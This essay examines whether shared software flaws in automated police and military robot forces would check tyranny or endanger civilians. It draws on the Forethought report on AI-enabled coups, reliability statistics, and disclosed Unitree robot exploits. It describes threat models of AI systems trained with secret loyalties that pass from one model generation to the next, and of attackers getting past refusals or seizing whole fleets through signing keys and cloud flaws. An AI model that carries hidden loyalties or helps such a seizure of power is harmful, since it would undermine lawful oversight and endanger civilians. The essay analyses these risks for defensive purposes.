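# Shared flaws in machine-enforced regimes: a check on tyranny or a danger to civilians

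## Why shared flaws matter to a regime enforced by machines

An automated force is a group of police or military machines that can coerce people without a human carrying out each act. Its machines would probably run the same software, check their orders with the same cryptographic keys (secret numbers used to confirm that a command is genuine) and recognise people with the same trained model. Every machine would then share any flaw in these components.

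Shared flaws might check tyranny by making a machine-enforced regime easier to stop than one that relies on human enforcers. They might also endanger civilians by exposing them to harm from the whole force at once. Both arguments are projections, because no state has a force of this kind yet.

### Rulers and the people who enforce their rule

A ruler cannot police a country alone. The people ordered to make arrests, clear a square or shoot can refuse, stall or defect. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built this dependence into a general theory of how leaders survive. The people with some say in who rules form the "selectorate". To stay in office, a leader needs the support of only a smaller group within it, the "winning coalition", and keeps that support by giving its members money, posts and status.

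Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, applied the theory to machines in a 2016 essay for the politics blog Duck of Minerva. While most of the debate at the time concerned war between states, Roff asked what an authoritarian government would do with such weapons at home, once they had spread far enough for any state to buy them. If linked to systems that track movements, social media and faces, the weapons could find and punish opponents cheaply. The leader would no longer need to pay a large police force or militia, and could frighten even the winning coalition into obedience. Human enforcers, in Roff's words, are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", which has always made systems of terror precarious.

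Roff considered two objections. The first is that institutions consist of people, who want something in return for their support. Roff agreed that this has been true of every regime so far, but replied that those regimes also relied on humans to do the terrorising, so they don't show what would happen without them. The second is that populations eventually rise up. Roff conceded more here, saying that they may or may not, depending on the regime's resources, foreign aid and technical capacity. The essay is openly a chain of hypotheticals. A reader's comment beneath it describes a version in which the machines need much less autonomy. If riot-control robots had remote human operators, a few operators could work under digital surveillance in a handful of buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them.

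Rulers' dependence on other people is also central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could seize power. "Today, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", they write, and they argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that constraint by replacing soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to one person. They consider people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders a crucial historical check. Their claim assumes AI well beyond that of 2025 and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They expect pressure to make such systems follow the law, but fear that a crisis or a determined head of state could override that pressure.

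AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, helps explain why refusal matters so much. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers facing a coup mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each watches what the others seem likely to do. A hated regime can last for years because every soldier expects the rest to obey, and it can fall in a day if plotters capture the radio station and change that expectation. Soldiers also belong to the society they police. Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that gave way to more democratic rule after discontent had spread through the country. A robot that executes orders regardless of what others do is unaffected by such expectations or by public discontent.

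### Common-mode failure

Suppose a traveller with an early flight sets three alarm clocks, all plugged into the same wall circuit. One power cut would stop all three, whereas separate faults would make the traveller oversleep only if every clock broke on the same night. The power cut causes a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at the same time from one shared cause. A fourth clock on the same circuit would not help in a power cut, but a battery-powered one would. The odds of losing every unit depend largely on how much the units share.

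In a fleet of machines, the shared cause is often a fault in code that every unit runs. A common-mode vulnerability is a shared flaw that an attacker or an accident could turn into a common-mode failure. To use a flaw they know about, attackers need an exploit, which is a working method of gaining access or control through it. A zero-day is a flaw that the system's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Makers change software in the field by sending an update, which is a new version of the program or model. A patch is an update that repairs a flaw. An update sent to every unit can therefore remove a shared flaw or introduce a new one.

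Human forces also have shared weaknesses, such as bad doctrine or a corrupt command, but these are less uniform than those of machines. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. But a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical weapon.

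### Stopping, changing hands and harming by mistake

Discussions of hacked or faulty robots often run together three outcomes that have little in common for the people living under the machines.

A shared flaw may stop the force. Its units crash, lose contact with their controllers or stand still, leaving the regime with no force to send for the moment. Someone who causes this on purpose disables the force. A stoppage can still be dangerous, since a machine can stop responding to its controllers while it is switched on. Scharre compares an armed machine in this state to a mad guard dog, because it can make an area as impassable as a minefield without firing a shot.

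Capture is different because the force keeps working but obeys someone else. In VICE's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked*, the strategist Peter W. Singer says that an attacker who gets into a weapon's software can make it do things its operator does not want. Civilians then depend on the intentions of whoever has taken control. The new controller may be a rival general, or a group of dissidents who order the machines back to their depots.

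The remaining case is an accident rather than an attack. The owner still commands the force, but a faulty update or a misreading of the surroundings causes it to harm people the owner did not want to harm.

A flaw that allows one of these outcomes need not allow the others. A bug that crashes a machine may give an attacker no way to steer it, and a model that misclassifies a walking stick as a rifle gives an attacker no access to the command system. Scharre groups hacking, enemy manipulation, unexpected interactions with the environment and ordinary software errors together as causes of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. That grouping makes sense for a commander, since the losses are the same whatever the cause. It is less useful for judging whether a shared flaw would free a population, which depends a good deal on whether the machines have stopped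 or come under someone else's control. The outcomes can also occur together, as in the coup that Davidson and colleagues imagine, where the attacker disables some systems and seizes the rest.

### The check argument

If a ruler dismisses most soldiers and police and relies on identical machines, opponents can stop the whole force with one exploit that works on every unit. They do not have to win over many people, each of whom risks punishment for moving too early. Dissidents, an engineer inside the programme or a foreign intelligence service might all look for such an exploit, and only one of them has to succeed. The ruler has also dismissed the people who could have stepped in when the machines stopped. A ruler who foresees this has to keep the programmers and technicians content, and so still depends on people whose loyalty can change, though on fewer of them.

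This form of the check argument is inferred from published claims but has not itself been published. Elisabeth Braw, writing for RUSI, the British defence think tank, calls machines "much more fragile than humans" because they cannot improvise or spot a problem for themselves, though Braw's subject is deterrence, not tyranny. The technical premise comes from Forethought, where Davidson and colleagues argue that military systems designed in a hurry by a single AI project may reuse so much software that a few vulnerabilities would compromise most of them.

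They draw the opposite conclusion from it, however. Their attacker is someone seizing power, in their example the president. This is a problem for the check argument, which works only if the regime's opponents get the exploit before an ambitious insider does. The argument is also weak because the use of a software flaw doesn't depend on how cruel an order is, as soldiers' refusal does. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order to fire on a peaceful crowd than an order to guard a bridge, but a flaw may go unused during a massacre or be used in a quarrel within the palace. At best, then, shared flaws replace a check that responds to abuse with one that depends on who finds them and when.

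### The danger argument

Scharre is the clearest published source for the danger argument, although he wrote about war. He starts from a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it could do after it begins to fail and before a human can correct it. This grows with several things:

- the hazard of the task, e.g. whether the machine carries a taser or 2,000-pound bombs, and whether it targets people or vehicles;
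- the delay between the failure and the correction;
- the speed at which the weapon engages targets, the ammunition it carries and the area it can reach.

Scharre adds that a military using identical weapons has to consider the combined effect of all units in operation at one time, because they may all fail together. A low probability of failure is not enough reassurance if a failure would involve the entire fleet.

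Scharre's best evidence is a case that people managed to contain. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Yet with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition sorties, there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. Human crews were part of the failure, but they were also able to regain control and stop the firing. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot, with nobody able to stop it, could have shot down far more. His argument is counterfactual, but it rests on a plain mechanism, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could have recurred at any battery.

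Applying this to a police force is again an inference, though a short one. A machine that polices a population works among civilians every day, and its targets are people. The hijacker that Davidson and colleagues describe would not need the entire force. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of the machines could carry out a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing.

Human forces also kill civilians, sometimes deliberately and on a large scale. Scharre concedes this, and also that a machine might err less often than a person. If so, an automated force could do less harm than a human one in most years and far more in a single year. The harm also depends heavily on whether a person still approves each use of force, since that person can halt a fault after the first victim. Scharre wrote that soldiers can dismiss an absurd order while autonomous systems cannot, but current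 AI models can weigh context and decline instructions. Davidson and colleagues want military AI trained to refuse unlawful commands. But units that run the same model would tend to refuse or comply together, and an attacker who finds a way past the refusal in one unit could probably use it on all of them.

### Police and military robots in late 2026

Weapons that select targets have been in use for decades. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz says about 40 militaries have deployed some autonomous weapon system since the early 1980s. More recently, the number of robots doing soldiers' work on the ground has grown, above all in Ukraine.

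Ukrainian forces use more than 1,000 ground robots a day, and in October 2026 these carried out 31,398 supply and evacuation missions, according to *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on the German newspaper Bild. In January they carried out a little over 7,500, according to *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (InternetUA, 2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting. One army corps plans to replace about a third of its front-line fighters with robots by the end of the year.

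Most of this work is haulage, and people remain closely involved with the machines that fight. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a clash in which human operators controlled two armed ground vehicles and three aerial drones that killed a five-man Russian squad. Ukraine later sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Autonomy is advancing in narrower tasks. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, along a route troops had scanned beforehand, while its crew watched for mines and drones. Bild also reports that some robots attack Russian positions on their own.

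Police robots are much further from coercing anyone. On 1 May 2026, the Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty. They direct cars, warn pedestrians and record violations, but they cannot stop or detain a person (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). The recordings go to a police centre, where a human decides what to do, and Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. Singapore aims to have humanoid robots helping with dangerous police work and prison tasks by 2028 (CNN Indonesia, 2026, *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti*). In the United States, Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robot systems over the past decade. NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) describes decline as well as growth in that history.

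The largest of these forces is not uniform either. Ukraine's defence ministry approved 60 domestic models of ground robot in 2025 and another 50 in the first months of 2026. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that the country may receive 50,000 of the vehicles this year, but that the lack of common standards among manufacturers makes them hard to operate at scale. For now that variety limits how far any one flaw can spread. But it also makes training crews and finding spare parts harder, so a government building a force from scratch would have practical reasons to buy one model in bulk.

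## How shared flaws change the odds

In a force of 10,000 machines, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing during a crisis, an average of 100 will fail. That average is the same whether or not the machines share flaws, because it depends only on each machine's own chance of failing. Shared flaws affect how far the number of failures in a particular crisis can stray from the average.

### The same average with different extremes

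Failures are independent if one machine's breakdown does not change the chance that another breaks down. Failures from worn motors and cracked lenses are nearly independent. If each of 10,000 machines has a 1% chance of failing, an average of 100 fail, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In nearly every crisis, between 70 and 130 machines fail, and the commander still has about 9,900. The chance that all of them fail is 0.01^10,000, which is effectively zero.

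At the other extreme, all failures have the same cause, which affects every unit, such as a bug that appears on a certain date. In 99 crises out of 100 no units fail, and in the remaining one they all do. The average is still 100 failures per crisis, but the standard deviation is about 995.

Most real forces would fall somewhere between these cases. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when two units fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. For n identical units that each fail with probability p, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

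n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 10,000 units, the (n − 1) term makes even a tiny correlation matter. Nobody would notice ρ = 0.01 by comparing two machines, but it raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety systems for nuclear plants and oil platforms have dealt with this problem for decades and usually call it "common-cause failure". Their most common tool is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, that the model splits a unit's failure rate into an independent part and a common-cause part. The factor β is the common-cause part divided by the total, which is the probability that a given failure had a common cause.

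With β = 0.1, each machine's 1 per cent chance of failure divides into 0.9 per cent from independent causes and 0.1 per cent from a shared cause. About 90 of the 10,000 machines fail in an ordinary crisis, but all of them fail in roughly one crisis in 1,000. The average is still about 100 failures per crisis, but total failure is now rare rather than practically impossible. A good record would be weak evidence against this risk, since a force with these odds has a 95 per cent chance of getting through 50 crises without a total failure.

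Spare machines do not help either. Rausand and Lundteigen analyse a system that needs one of two channels to work and another that needs two of three, and the common-cause term is the same in both. A regime that doubled its force to 20,000 would still face the same 0.1 per cent risk.

In the model, a common cause disables every unit, which is too strong an assumption for a force in which some machines are switched off or run older software. The value of β is also uncertain. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist for estimating β that gives 0.5 to 5 per cent for the processors that make decisions and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and the parts that act, so a β of 0.1 is at the top of its range. But Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores behind these values seem somewhat arbitrary, and the checklist is meant for a few redundant channels in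 an industrial plant, not for thousands of networked robots.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta-factor model to software in digital control systems, where a common-cause failure requires both a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" that links the components. In a robot force, the bug would be the cause and the identical software would be part of the coupling. But identical software repeats a mistake only when it receives the same input, and 10,000 patrols in different streets receive different inputs. Even when every machine runs the same code, β therefore approaches 1 only for flaws whose trigger can reach all of them at about the same time.

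### Why both arguments need the rare total failure

The argument that shared flaws check tyranny and the argument that they endanger civilians both depend on this small chance of total failure. A regime can withstand the loss of 130 machines in a bad week. If its opponents need half of the force to stop before they can hold the capital, independent breakdowns will virtually never be enough. A shared flaw gives them a 0.1 per cent chance if β = 0.1, or a 1 per cent chance if all failures are shared.

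The calculation is the same if the fault makes machines attack bystanders instead of stopping. A hundred such machines scattered across a country would kill people, but working machines or human police could isolate each one. If all 10,000 malfunctioned, there might be nobody left to intervene. The argument that shared flaws endanger civilians depends on this difference. If every faulty machine did the same amount of harm regardless of the others, expected harm would be equal in all the cases above, and only its timing would differ. Simultaneous failures raise expected harm only when total harm grows faster than the number of faulty machines, for example because hospitals overflow or rescuers cannot get through.

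It would therefore be inconsistent to treat total failure as likely when it favours dissidents but negligible when it threatens civilians. The odds of the two outcomes can still differ, but no one has data on how often a shared flaw in armed police robots would lead to one rather than the other.

These calculations also treat failures as random, but attackers choose when to strike. For an attack, the 1 per cent is the probability that somebody has a working exploit and decides to use it. Attackers also have good reason to look for flaws that all the machines share, so β is probably higher for attacks than for breakdowns, which strengthens both arguments.

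### Independently written programs

A government worried about total failure could order its machines from several suppliers, hoping their flaws would differ. Software engineers tested a version of this idea long ago. In "N-version programming", separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are independent, two programs will rarely fail on the same input.

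In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

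Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson traced some of these to gaps in the students' understanding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers remembered that the angle between them can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees.

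Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application, and said that several versions might still be worth having, though less reliable than the theory predicted. The result was still disputed, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that some advocates of the method had misdescribed their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) followed up this experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with a method closer to how a government would get its software today. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help. They used five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently.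 There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs both failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Failures remain when two of the three programs share a mistake, because a vote only removes mistakes that one program makes alone.

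In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed, but less than 30 per cent when one model had written them all. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. Using different suppliers therefore adds some independence, but less than half of what the simple calculation assumes.

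### Correlated errors between AI companies

An automated force would also rely on models to make judgements, such as whether a person is a threat. Most of the evidence on shared errors in judgement comes from language models answering questions, so it applies to armed robots only by analogy. But the findings consistently point in the same direction.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as expected, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies and designs.

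Better models may not make total failure less likely. In the beta-factor model, the chance of total failure is the failure rate multiplied by β. If each machine's failure rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent while β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, ordinary failures would become much rarer, but the chance of total failure would stay at 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that the failure rate and β could move in these directions.

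Adding more companies brings quickly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. From the average correlation of 0.39, Kohli calculated that the panel carried as much information as about 2.2 independent voters, and that adding more similar models could never raise this above about 2.6. Some items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

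*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. If the pattern were similar for decisions about using force, replacing human officers with machines from three companies would still make errors more correlated than before.

A model's confidence also gives little warning of its errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions, and consistently repeated them when asked again. There were only 12 such answers, too few to rule out coincidence.

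The average correlation between pairs of machines also does not determine the most important number, the chance that all of them fail together. Suppose three machines each fail on half of all days, with no correlation between any two of them. All three might fail together on a quarter of days, on an eighth, or never. Chen (2026) proved the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and then looked for the effect in 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of mathematics problems, all the models failed together on 5.2 per cent of problems, about twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. That figure rests on 17 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A government that checked its suppliers two at a time could still underestimate the risk of all of them failing at once.

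Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the case of two suppliers. If they fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is:

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the models' internal states, that share rose slightly. The models' error rates mattered at least as much as their families. If two fleets each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the same correlation of 0.26 gives a 0.27 per cent chance that both fail. That is lower than the 1 per cent chance for a single fleet, but 27 times the 0.01 per cent chance if the failures were independent.

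### Buying from several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues recommend this kind of diversity in the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. They want several companies to provide autonomous military systems, so that no company could carry out a coup by subverting its own products. This is not enough, they add, if all the companies use AI from one project to design or pilot their machines, because that project could subvert all the machines. So they also recommend having several AI projects, which could monitor each other's systems as well.

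Their main concern is a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden instruction to obey someone outside the chain of command. Diversity should protect better against this than against honest mistakes. Two companies' models may well misjudge the same situation because they learned from the same material, but the companies are unlikely to plant the same hidden instruction unless they conspire.

Several parts of the machines would probably remain common even with many suppliers:

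- chips, since a flaw in a widely used processor can expose whatever software runs on it;
- software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers reuse for tasks like networking and image processing;
- training data, which can give separately built models the same blind spots;
- cryptography, because a regime that wants to command every machine through one system needs them all to accept the same kind of signed order.

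The regime's own specification is also a shared part, since every supplier would inherit its mistakes. Together, the shared parts set a minimum risk of total failure. If that minimum is 0.1 per cent, adding a fifth or a tenth supplier will not lower it.

Diversity also raises the chance that an attacker captures at least one fleet. The table divides the 10,000 machines equally among suppliers and rests on the generous assumption that the fleets share nothing. Each fleet has a 1 per cent chance of falling to an attacker, who then gets all its machines.

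| Suppliers | Chance that at least one fleet falls | Part of the force in each fleet | Chance that every fleet falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | all | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | half | 0.01% |
| 4 | 3.9% | a quarter | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 | 9.6% | a tenth | practically nil |

The average loss is 100 machines in every row. Adding suppliers makes a total loss much less likely but a partial loss more likely, because an attacker has more separate systems to try. The real trade-off could be worse, since a government that splits one testing budget among ten suppliers may get weaker security from each.

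Whether diversity helps or hinders attackers depends on how much of the force they need. Dissidents who need the whole force to stop must find a way into every fleet, so diversity removes most of the advantage they would have under the check argument. Someone plotting a coup may need only one fleet, if Davidson is right that a tenth of the machines could be enough. With ten suppliers, the plotter's chance of getting a tenth of the machines is nearly ten times the chance of getting the whole force if a single supplier had built it. The other nine fleets might fight back, which is one reason rulers have often split their forces. For civilians, diversity makes an attack by the whole force less likely, but it raises the chance that an attacker will take over some of the machines and that the rest will be sent to fight those machines.

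## How one flaw can reach every machine

A flaw shared by 10,000 machines does nothing until something triggers it, so an attacker who wants to stop or steer the whole force needs a way to reach every machine. The attacker could take over a central system that all the machines accept instructions from, such as the server that sends out updates, and could then reach the fleet in minutes. The attacker could instead infect one machine and let it infect others nearby, but the infection would spread only as fast as machines come within range of each other.

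### The parts that a fleet shares

Besides disabling or capturing a machine, an attacker may use a flaw to spy by copying what its cameras and microphones record while it keeps working normally.

| Shared part | What a flaw there could allow | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Disabling, capture or spying | Each unit the attacker can contact, sometimes spreading from unit to unit |
| Model weights | Mostly misjudgements; capture if someone has trained in a hidden instruction | Every unit that meets the trigger |
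| Update channel and signing keys | Disabling, capture or spying | Every unit that installs the update, almost at once |
| Cloud service | Disabling, capture or spying | Every connected unit at once |
| Radio link | Disabling by jamming, spying by eavesdropping, capture by false orders | Units within radio range |
| Command account | Capture, or disabling by an order to stand down | Every unit under that account at once |

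Firmware is the built-in software that runs a robot's motors, sensors and radios. A serious flaw in it can give an attacker "root" access, which is full control of the robot's computer. Even if all the robots have identical firmware, the attacker still has to reach each one.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it recognises and decides. A flaw in them affects how the robot responds to what it sees or hears, so it usually causes mistakes and gives no access to the computer. A model with a secret loyalty is an exception. In the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues imagine the head of an AI project ordering its AI systems to build such a loyalty into all future models. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until the army is using drones, tanks and communication networks that contain it. In 2025 they thought it would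 be very difficult to do this secretly to a prominent AI system, but expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research.

The update channel can replace both firmware and weights. Makers usually protect it with a digital signature. The maker uses a secret signing key to compute a number from the update, and each robot checks that number with a matching public key. If anyone changes the update or signs it with a different key, the check fails. But someone who steals the signing key can send every robot their own program, which the robots will install as genuine. That program could block all later updates, so the owner might have to repair each machine by hand.

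Many robots also stay connected to their maker's cloud service, which may hold their keys or pass on commands from a phone app. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the service doesn't need to go near a robot. The *Schedule* for the December 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, lists a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who used a cloud flaw to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. They wrote that the attack worked on any G1 connected to the internet.

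Radio attacks are more local, unless the link runs through a satellite. At the same congress, Nadia Heninger and Annie Dai described using an ordinary satellite dish to receive unencrypted government, company and infrastructure traffic. Such eavesdropping lets someone spy on a force but not command it. Jamming can cut machines off from their controllers, but a machine that can work without orders may carry on.

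The command account is the login or key that officials use to give orders. An attacker might be able to take it over by stealing a password or threatening an official, without using a software flaw. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders should pass through several officials or need their joint approval. An attacker would then have to compromise several people. But a ruler who bought machines to depend on fewer people would have little reason to accept these limits.

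### What researchers found in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap enough for independent researchers to buy and take apart, which is a major reason so many of their flaws are public. Fewer known flaws in another maker's robots would therefore not show that those robots are safer. All Unitree models run firmware derived from one codebase, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws. The codebase has two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 robot dog.

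On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an exploit that gives anyone within Bluetooth range full control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots protected their wireless set-up with encryption keys written permanently into the firmware, and did not properly check the set-up data they received. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes an analysis by the company Alias Robotics, which found the same key in every G1 and in other Unitree models. A researcher who extracts the key from one of these robots therefore has it for all of them.

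The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot, briefly disabling it. They inferred the more serious possibilities from the access the flaw gives. An attacker could install a hidden program that copies data and blocks new firmware, and an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Makris said this might give an attacker "an army of robots". TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real-world spread would depend on how owners had configured and patched their robots.

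The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

The next disclosure came in February 2026, when the hacker group AHA! reported a weakness in the encryption of Unitree's firmware updates (*CVE-2026-1442*, 2026). Outsiders can obtain the key material that protects the update files, so they could alter an update and a robot would still accept it. The weakness appears to affect every product Unitree was selling at the time, according to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. An attacker could therefore prepare a false update for the whole range, but there was no publicly documented way to get it into a robot without the owner's knowledge. The attacker would still have to take over the distribution server or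 deceive the owners.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed an attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid robot, which Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) calls UniBLEed. The attack combines weaknesses in the robot's Bluetooth connection, its firmware and Unitree's cloud service (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). Only Unitree's servers could unlock the key that protected a robot's connections, but they did so for anyone with a free account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. This one missing check weakened the protection of every G1, though an attacker still had to be within Bluetooth range of a robot to exploit it.

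Laflamme gained full control of a G1 robot without plugging in a cable and showed that a compromised robot could attack another. He tested this on two robots in the same room, so nobody knows how far an infection would spread through a real fleet. He also wrote that an intruder with full control could, for example, spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's AI models and switch off collision checks on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms, but his test did not demonstrate these actions.

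INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists the affected product as the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. This time Unitree cooperated closely. It added the missing ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for this and a second set of flaws. The new check protected every G1 from strangers' accounts at once, but the firmware flaws needed a separate repair on the robots. At the end of August there was still no confirmed firmware fix, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

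Makris told IEEE Spectrum that Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2, one of the affected models, and that the force did not respond when the researchers tried to warn it about UniPwn. This was a trial of a commercial robot, and a state would probably protect an armed robot force better. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and use isolated Wi-Fi networks, which would block the wireless route that both UniPwn and UniBLEed use. A fleet that kept Bluetooth on would be most exposed when its robots were parked together to charge.

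### A weakness that could cross suppliers

A government that bought from ten makers would not depend on any single company's firmware, such as Unitree's, but all ten would probably use the same few cryptographic algorithms. Engineers trust an algorithm after many people have tried and failed to break it, so they rely on a small number of well-tested designs. A mathematical weakness in one of these algorithms would affect every product that uses it, even if each maker had programmed it correctly, whereas a coding error affects only the products that contain that code.

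*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses of this kind in algorithms that help to keep the internet secure. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they are as old as the algorithms. The companies reported them to the US government and are not publishing their methods.

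They did not name the algorithms, and the danger for a robot force depends heavily on which ones are weak. A weakness in an encryption algorithm might let someone spy on machines from several suppliers, while one in a signature algorithm might let an attacker forge orders or updates. There is no public evidence that the discoveries affect the signatures on updates.

Governments have confirmed the discoveries but are not treating them as an emergency. US agencies said the discoveries affect some systems now in use but are not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain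 "the domain of national security". If the discovery applied to an automated force at all, a foreign state would be better placed to use it than a group of dissidents.

The remedy is to switch to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Switching is easier for a web server than for a machine in the field. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the US National Security Agency has told operators of the most sensitive American systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they cannot patch. The agency also warned that systems bought today may rely on the same cryptography for years.

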